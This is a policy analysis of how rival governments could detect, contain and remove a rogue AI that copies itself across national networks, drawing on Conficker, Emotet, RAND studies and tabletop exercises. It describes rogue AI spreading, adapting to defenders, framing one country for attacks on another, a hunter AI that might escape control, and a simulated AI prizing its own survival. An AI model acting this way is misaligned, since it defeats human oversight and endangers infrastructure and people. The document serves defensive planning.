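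| A removes each day | B removes each day | Long-run change per day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | +3% | 2,830 |
| 100% | 10% | +2.6% | 2,270 |
| 50% | 13% | −0.5% | 1,040 |
| 50% | 30% | −20% | 2 |

Even if A removed every copy in its network every day, the total would still grow by 2.6% a day, because the copies in B's network would keep multiplying. Raising B's removal rate from 10% to 13% would stop the growth. If A shares data that lets B raise its rate to 30%, the total shrinks by about 20% a day and the AI is almost gone within a month. A benefits directly, because it would otherwise have about 300 copies in its own network after 30 days. An extra engineer would therefore do the most good in B's network, but A's engineers aren't allowed to work there.

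A could instead cut its connection to B. A's network would be clean in about two weeks, but the number of copies in B's network would grow by 8% a day and reach about 10,000 after a month, because none would move to A and be destroyed there. The result would be similar if the AI noticed that copies in A seldom survive and stopped sending them there.

The example assumes that B never runs out of computers for the AI to use. If B did, growth would stop, but copies would keep arriving in A. The example also assumes that B wants to remove the AI. If the AI harms mainly A, B's government may do as little about it as some governments do about criminals who rob only foreigners, and better data won't change that.

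### The Conficker Working Group

Defenders in rival countries have faced the same malicious program before. In November 2008, a worm called Conficker began infecting Windows computers whose owners had not installed a patch Microsoft had released the previous month. The worm joined these computers into a *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines that its author could command. Each machine generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and tried to contact them for instructions, so the author needed to register only one of them to send commands.

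The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the response. Volunteers worked out how the worm generated its addresses and registered or blocked them first. The group included Microsoft, antivirus companies such as Symantec and F-Secure, university researchers, and the companies that run domains such as .com and .info. ICANN, which coordinates internet names worldwide, waived its registration fees. The waiver mattered because a similar effort against another botnet, Srizbi, had collapsed after about two weeks for lack of money.

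From late December some of the addresses ended in .cn, so the group needed China's help to block them. Members had worried about getting it, but the Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday and blocked the addresses, which they could do within their own domain without revealing anything. Sharing data was harder. Georgia Tech, a university that the competing companies accepted as neutral, held the data the group collected from infected machines. China collected its own data, and attempts to exchange data with the United States caused conflict in the group.

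The author adapted by releasing a version in February 2009 that generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 countries' domains, and the group had less than three weeks to prepare. Most of the national registries cooperated, though a few said their own laws prevented it. Nearly a million machines still upgraded to the new version, some because the group overlooked two addresses in March. Machines running it could also pass updates directly to one another, which blocking addresses could not stop. In April the author used that route to install spam software and a fake antivirus program.

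The group largely kept the worm's author from using the older versions, which were on most of the infected machines. But it didn't clean those machines, and members called this their biggest failure. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried the older versions, many of them in India and Brazil. The Rendon Group suggests that pirated copies of Windows were one reason, because their users were less likely to install patches.

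Leaving infected machines uncleaned would be a worse failure against a rogue AI than it was against Conficker. A machine infected with Conficker did little harm without instructions from the worm's author, whereas a copy of a rogue AI can decide for itself what to do next. Cutting that copy off from the others may slow it down, but someone still has to find and delete it.

### The Emotet takedown

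Police went further against Emotet, a botnet whose operators hired it out to other criminals. The Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took part, according to Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports that police took over the botnet in January 2021 after a two-year investigation. Emotet ran on several hundred servers. Ukrainian police identified two suspects, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021).

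Riehle's *EMOTET Disrupted* explains that the police took control of Emotet from the inside and redirected infected machines to their own servers. They used those servers to send an update that deleted Emotet from the machines that April. The Conficker group had never managed to clean machines without their owners' help. But some of Emotet's operators were still free, and in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown, they began rebuilding it through computers that another botnet, TrickBot, had already infected.

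The eight countries were on good terms and had little reason to fear each other's police. If a country sent an update that deleted files from machines in a rival country, it would look like the attack on the clinics' server. A rogue AI might also have no operators to arrest or central servers to seize.

### Whether one country could do it alone

If a rival won't cooperate, a government may look for a way to remove the AI everywhere on its own. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three ways the United States might try to do this. The study assumes an AI so dangerous that enormous collateral damage might be acceptable.

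The most extreme option for removing a rogue AI is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Each explosion would strongly affect about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. Data centres might therefore survive while the power grid failed, and people would need the grid to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might respond with their own weapons.

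Shutting down the internet would also need foreign help. The large network companies that carry most traffic could make nearly all of the internet unreachable by withdrawing their routes, but most of them are probably outside the United States. The US government has more influence over the system that translates web names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its main servers are American. But if those servers were shut down, stored copies of their records would keep most names working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names. Physically disconnecting everything is not feasible because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and defenders would then have to remove it without the internet.

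Vermeer thinks fighting the rogue AI with other AI is more likely to work, although the approach is highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might itself escape control.

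A hunter/killer AI is a defender AI that operates regardless of borders. If A released one to clean B's network, B would have real evidence that A was overreaching, evidence that a rogue AI might otherwise have to fake.

Vermeer chose these options because one country might carry them out quickly without consulting others, but concludes that none is likely to be reliable. Governments that had planned together before a crisis would have better options, such as rapid local action in many countries at once. For example, B can cut the power to one of its own data centres in minutes, whereas A might need a missile to disable it.

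### Less drastic countermeasures

Other measures aim to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, protect likely targets, detect an autonomous AI, or disrupt it once it is running. A country can start on most of them alone, but a rival's help can make each more effective.

| Measure | What one country can do | What it needs from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding AI models | Limit how much data can leave its data centres | Equal care with the rival's own models |
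| Repairing software | Fix flaws on its own machines | Early warning of flaws the rival has found |
| Setting decoys | Study copies that attack its networks | Records from the rival's decoys |
| Checking who rents computing power | Refuse anonymous customers | Similar checks, or the AI will rent abroad |
| Cutting power or connections | Stop copies at home | Action in data centres the rival controls |

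Some of these are already practical. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 86% and repaired 68% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, at an average cost of $152 per task. Installing repairs takes much longer than writing them. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using. A hospital can't switch off its equipment whenever a repair arrives, so networks like B may stay weak even if the repair is free.

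Detection depends more on cooperation. One cloud company might notice an odd payment, another might see a burst of failed logins, and a hospital in a third country might find a file missing. None of them would have reason to suspect a rogue AI until someone combined the three reports. Victims of human hackers face this problem too, but an AI that runs many copies at once can spread its activity more thinly.

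Even if defenders cooperate well, they may not remove every copy. Continuous pressure might only keep the number of copies low, as policing does with cybercrime. But an early rogue AI might die out with little action from defenders if it couldn't get enough money or computing power to keep running.

### Who shares with whom in 2026

The main dispute between American and Chinese AI companies is about *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Bessent had already suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and Xiao reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards.

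This dispute makes it harder to hunt a rogue AI. A rogue AI that uses a developer's model through stolen accounts may send huge numbers of automated requests, and so does a company distilling the model. If an American developer asks a Chinese cloud provider who is behind a group of suspicious accounts, the provider can't tell whether the developer is looking for a rogue AI or a company distilling its model.

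Defensive help also stops at the border between the rivals. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, and it set up Project Glasswing to help other organisations protect themselves. By July the project included 150 organisations in 15 countries but no Chinese institutions, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and the US government later restricted the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users. There is good reason to restrict access, because a model that finds flaws can also help attackers. But in the two-network example, giving access only to A strengthens A and leaves B as it was.

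American AI companies share more with one another. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Even so, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence only after the July 2026 intrusion.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It promises shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the Call sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join. The alerts may help companies that already talk to each other, but they don't connect the United States and China, the two governments whose distrust matters most.

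On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete fiercely, warned in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They say that newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, and both plan to adopt them by mid-2027.

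Withholding the methods protects everyone who hasn't switched yet, but it also prevents a Chinese official from checking the warning. The official may even suspect that the recommended standards contain a hidden weakness, since the US standards agency withdrew a random-number generator in 2014 after reports that the National Security Agency had built a backdoor into it. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed the new findings, The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), but it did so after a briefing from Washington, so Beijing is unlikely to regard the confirmation as independent.

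### What rivals can share without trust

The safest things to share are those the recipient can check and use without giving anyone else access to its network. A could send B the digital fingerprint of a file that the rogue AI leaves behind, and B's own defender could search for it. If B finds the file on a machine that is behaving strangely, the warning was useful whatever A's motives were. But if the fingerprint matches a program that runs B's railways, B should examine the program before deleting anything, because A may have made a mistake or may be trying to cause damage.

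A defender can also use tools from the rival side if it runs them itself, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model could still have given bad advice, and the staff would have had to check its conclusions against the logs to catch it.

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the US and Chinese governments also share methods for testing models, keeping them inside secure environments and protecting likely targets. Neither side would have to offer anything in return. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government adopts a method because it finds it useful, so neither has to verify that the other has done the same. Both would need to send technical experts to the discussions. At talks in Geneva in 2024, Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and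 the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

Addresses are harder to share, because a full list would show what each side monitors. Scrambling each entry with a hash function would not hide it, because there are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older and still common type, and a computer could scramble them all in minutes and look for matches. A technique called *private set intersection* avoids this. Each government scrambles its list with a secret key and sends it to the other, which scrambles it again with its own key. The order of the keys does not affect the result, so an address on both lists ends up looking the same, while the rest stay unreadable. The two governments learn which addresses they both suspect and little else. A dishonest government could add guesses to its list to find out what its rival knows, so the two should agree on a maximum list length.

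### Whether shared data helps a rival attack

Security officials will object that anything they give a rival's defenders may also help that rival's hackers. The objection is strong for some data, such as details of an unrepaired flaw, which are as useful to a hostile government as to a rogue AI. Attackers begin using newly published flaws after about five days on average, according to Verizon's report. The objection is much weaker for a fingerprint of the AI's files, which identifies the intruder but reveals little about the network it entered.

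Suppose copies of the rogue AI arriving from B would do 10 units of harm to A over the next few months, and sharing data would prevent 8 of those units. If a hostile B could use the data for an attack that would do A 40 units of harm, A should share only if it thinks the chance of such an attack is below 20%. If A first repairs the flaws that the data would reveal, the harm from an attack might fall to 10 units, and sharing would be worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack was below 80%.

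The rogue AI may do more damage than the rival if it reads the data A sends. Conficker's author seemed to follow the working group's efforts and changed the worm in response. By late March 2009 the group's main mailing list had at least 300 members, and some feared that the author was among them. A rogue AI inside B's network might read whatever A sends and change its files before B has finished searching. A should therefore send the data to a few named people, on machines not connected to the networks they are about to search. Both sides should also expect fingerprints to lose their value quickly and be ready to send new ones.

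A can usually wait to share anything until it has made its repairs. At the long-run rates in the two-network example, a week's delay would let the number of copies grow by about 23%. Once B was removing 30% a day, the two defenders could undo that growth in about a day.

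## Rehearsing an incident and testing whether a defence is ready

Plans like these can fail the first time anyone uses them. Pakistan's presidential staff skipped some of their own checks when the hoax call came in 2008. Ministers who have agreed to wait for evidence may likewise forget the agreement at four in the morning, with hospitals losing power. A rehearsal can expose such failures before a real incident does. Repeating it enough times can also give a rough idea of how often the defence would fail.

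### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The most relevant public rehearsal is an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The players needed no preparation. They represented the interests of an assigned post but did not have to imitate the person who held it.

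In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and nobody knew what they wanted.

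In all four runs the players debated who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

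The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing to help search its networks. A rogue AI that made Washington suspect China for even a few days might gain a lot, because the mobilisation could destroy the cooperation needed later.

The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them to respond more aggressively. Fear of a second blackout could influence the ministers in January as much as the evidence about the first.

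Once the players knew that the agents were responsible, their view of China changed. In every run they said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and they wanted Washington and Beijing to set up a back channel before any crisis. But they also worried that China or another state would take advantage of American weakness, and asked for ways to deter that. The two aims may conflict, because Beijing could mistake ships sent to deter it for an attacking force.

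Many players thought the United States lacked the means to respond. They wanted to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace its owner and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. But most people with those skills work for private companies, and the evidence would be on networks the government does not own. The players did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether anyone could shut them down without shutting down everything else. They also wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and healthcare.

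Players in all four runs wanted to attack the rogue AI but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer, one of the exercise's authors, has found unreliable. Players in only one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to coordinate these actions.

Some measures made sense whoever was guilty. The players would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots. A government can rehearse these measures in detail now, because none of them depends on identifying the culprit.

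### What the four runs could not test

Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what officials would argue about and what they would need, and it did that well. It cannot show how often a real government would make the wrong decision, because there were only four runs and the organisers adjusted the scenario between them.

The players also differed from a real cabinet. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND chose many of the officials because they had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, so they had probably thought about rogue AI more than most cabinet members have. A real cabinet might take much longer to consider rogue AI as an explanation.

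A more serious limit is that the organisers supplied the attribution, so the players did not have to weigh conflicting evidence in the second turn or persuade China to accept their conclusion.

No rival could misread the players' actions, and if the players sent forces towards Taiwan, nobody responded by sending more. Nobody played the rogue AI, so it could not adapt to the players' plans or try to turn the two governments against each other.

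RAND intends to run the scenario again, possibly giving players rapid attribution or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those runs with the first four could show whether such improvements change players' decisions. More runs are feasible, since *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants on a different scenario, about an AI-generated virus.

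### The European exercises and the missing Chinese players

Officials can lose time even when they know who is attacking. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's maker was no longer enough.

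The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. A government whose defender had damaged a neighbour's network would be similarly tempted to accept a reassuring explanation from the defender's developer.

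The Europeans were less united on cooperation than RAND's American players were in their second turn. They debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. The comparison is loose because the European scenario involved criminals, not a rogue AI that could give rivals a common enemy.

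No public exercise has had Chinese participants playing Beijing's side of a rogue AI incident, or anyone playing a rogue AI that tries to frame one rival's defender for an attack on the other. Several exercises have partly filled these gaps.

*Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise in which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, gave players unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then added signs of foreign interference. Players in such an exercise have to keep more than one explanation open, as the ministers did. Steven Adler played the AI in a simulation based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he recounts that a dice roll gave his character values that put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. In another game of this kind, the AI players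 exploited conflicts between the human players. That is close to the danger discussed here, but the game was about a race to build superintelligence and did not test how investigators handle a staged attack.

Software can also play the rival. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of Congress faced an AI agent playing Beijing during a crisis over Taiwan. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the agent's training drew on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an opponent is always available, but it can only misread American actions in ways that its makers' material suggests, and Chinese officials might misread them differently.

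Chinese and American experts discuss these dangers. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported on one unofficial meeting, and a contributor to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* writes that such talks have continued quietly and covered loss of control. An exercise would be a natural next step. Baptista and Chen report that experts from both countries want their governments to prepare for an action by an AI that leaves them only minutes to judge whether the other side attacked.

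Companies have been rehearsing too, though mostly for other problems. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has practised sharing information with AI companies and used one exercise to test a draft response plan, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), citing Axios, reports that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are preparing for the political backlash after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Neither kind of exercise tests whether two parties who distrust each other can agree on what happened.

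### A test with hidden causes and two teams

A better test would put two teams in separate rooms, one for the home government and one for the neighbour. Each would have ministers, investigators and operators of a defender AI. Before each drill, an organiser would draw the cause at random and seal it in an envelope. The cause might be an attack ordered by the neighbour's government, a malfunction in the neighbour's defender AI, an attack by criminals, or an incident staged by a third team.

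If the draw makes the neighbour guilty, its team receives a secret order to attack and then deny it. These drills are essential because if the neighbour were always innocent, the home team would soon learn to trust every denial, and a perfect score would not show that it could recognise a false one.

Researchers have already used random assignment in war games. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 214 people in 48 teams faced an American-Chinese crisis in which a new AI weapon did not perform as intended. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. They also varied whether China wanted to escalate or to preserve the status quo. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a randomised trial from 2023, which used crisis games to vary what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI. In a test of rival defenders, the organisers would randomise who was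 responsible for the incident.

Each team would see the evidence on its own network and whatever the other team chose to send over the incident channel. Each would give its orders to the organisers, who would tell the other team only what that team could observe. If the home ministers put some forces on alert as a precaution, the neighbour's team would see the forces move without hearing the reason, and might put its own forces on alert. RAND's exercise could not produce this kind of mistake.

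The third team would try to make the two governments fight or to keep them from working together. It should be free to do nothing, because a rogue AI may gain most by hiding. Some drills should therefore begin with copies of a mock rogue AI on both networks and no visible attack. The organisers should keep the third team's methods secret, since a published list of successful deceptions would help real attackers. They should also disconnect the practice networks from the internet, so that no AI mistakes a real website for part of the drill, as an OpenAI model once did.

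Players will know that some incidents are staged. If a third of all drills involve a rogue AI, they will suspect one much sooner than real ministers would, and the results will look too good. The organisers can reduce this problem by hiding the proportion, changing it between series and including many dull incidents with ordinary causes. They can't remove it, because the players will still know they are in an exercise.

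Getting real rivals to take part would be harder, because taking part would reveal how each makes decisions. They could start with parallel exercises, in which each government runs the same script at home and shares only a summary of the results. Some Chinese experts favour joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Until rivals agree to take part, retired officials and foreign specialists could play their role. A government should still tell its rival before it holds a large drill. In November 1983 some Soviet forces went on heightened alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated the release of nuclear weapons, although historians disagree about how seriously Moscow feared a real attack.

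### What to measure

The organisers should settle their definitions before the first drill. Otherwise, a team that cuts off the wrong country's network traffic can argue afterwards that it was only a precaution.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Wrongful retaliation | Share of drills with an innocent neighbour in which the home team deliberately harms it |
| Missed attacks | Share of drills with a guilty neighbour in which the home team fails to identify it before the drill ends |
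| Time to a shared account | Time from the first alert until both teams agree in writing on a cause that matches the sealed envelope |
| Time to removal | Time from the first alert until no copy of the mock rogue AI is running on either network |

The organisers have to report the first two measures together, because a team that never blames anyone will avoid all wrongful retaliation but miss every attack. If a team correctly identifies a guilty neighbour and decides not to strike back, the organisers should record that separately as a policy choice, not as a missed attack.

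Retaliating after a malfunction is wrongful if the home government's policy is to punish only deliberate attacks. If the policy also covers malfunctions, only drills in which somebody else caused the damage should count towards the first measure.

The time teams take to agree on what happened is a useful measure only in scenarios where the neighbour did not order the attack, since a guilty team will not admit it. Quick agreement on a false explanation should count as a failure. Two teams that blame criminals within an hour while the rogue AI continues to spread have done worse than two that are still arguing.

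Average time to removal can mislead if the organisers count only the successful drills. Suppose that in six of ten drills the teams clear both networks in two days, and in the other four they never finish. The two-day average would leave out the four failures. The organisers should report the unfinished drills. They should also give the results for each network separately, because copies on the weaker network can keep reinfecting the stronger one.

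### What fifty clean drills prove

If a team completes 50 independent drills with an innocent neighbour and never retaliates wrongly, the result rules out a true rate of wrongful retaliation above about 6% at 95% confidence, but is compatible with any lower rate. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 5.8%.

| Drills with no wrongful retaliation | Highest true rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
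|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

At a rate of 6%, a government that faced ten staged incidents would have a 46% chance of retaliating against an innocent neighbour at least once. One wrongful retaliation in the 50 drills would raise the highest plausible rate to about 9%.

Only drills with an innocent neighbour count towards the 50, so if the neighbour is guilty half the time, the organisers need about 100 drills in all. It is also hard to make the drills independent. If five teams each do ten drills against the same trick, and a team that sees through it once will always see through it, the organisers learn little more than they would from five drills, and five clean drills can't rule out a rate of 45%.

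Fifty two-hour drills with 24 players each would take 2,400 hours of people's time, not counting the third team or the organisers. That is a lot to ask of ministers, but little compared with the harm a blackout would do. Other parts of the defence are easier to test many times. Engineers can run a defender's automatic responses thousands of times on a practice network, and an officer can test a call-back in ten minutes. Language models could play the ministers in extra runs, but they have behaved too inconsistently in simulated crises for those runs to count towards the final results.

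Even 300 clean drills would test only the deceptions that the third team tried. A rogue AI might find a better one, so the organisers should keep changing the third team and treat the figures in the table as optimistic.

### What an assessor should ask to see

An outside assessor with only a few days and no access to the secret parts of a defence would learn the most from these records and demonstrations.

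| Ask to see | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Results of all drills with hidden causes, including abandoned ones | The neighbour was never guilty, or the players knew the cause beforehand |
| The raw evidence behind one mock decision to retaliate | Several reports rest on the same source |
| An attempt to make the defender act on a foreign practice machine without approval | Only the defender's instructions forbid it, and it still has working passwords |
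| An unannounced call-back at night, with the main line switched off | Staff skip the check, or the second route fails too |
| A substation running with its outside connections cut | The operators have a written plan but have never tried it |
| The last removal drill, with separate results for each network | Copies survived on the weaker network, and the summary left them out |
| The changes made after the last failed drill | The same failure happened again |
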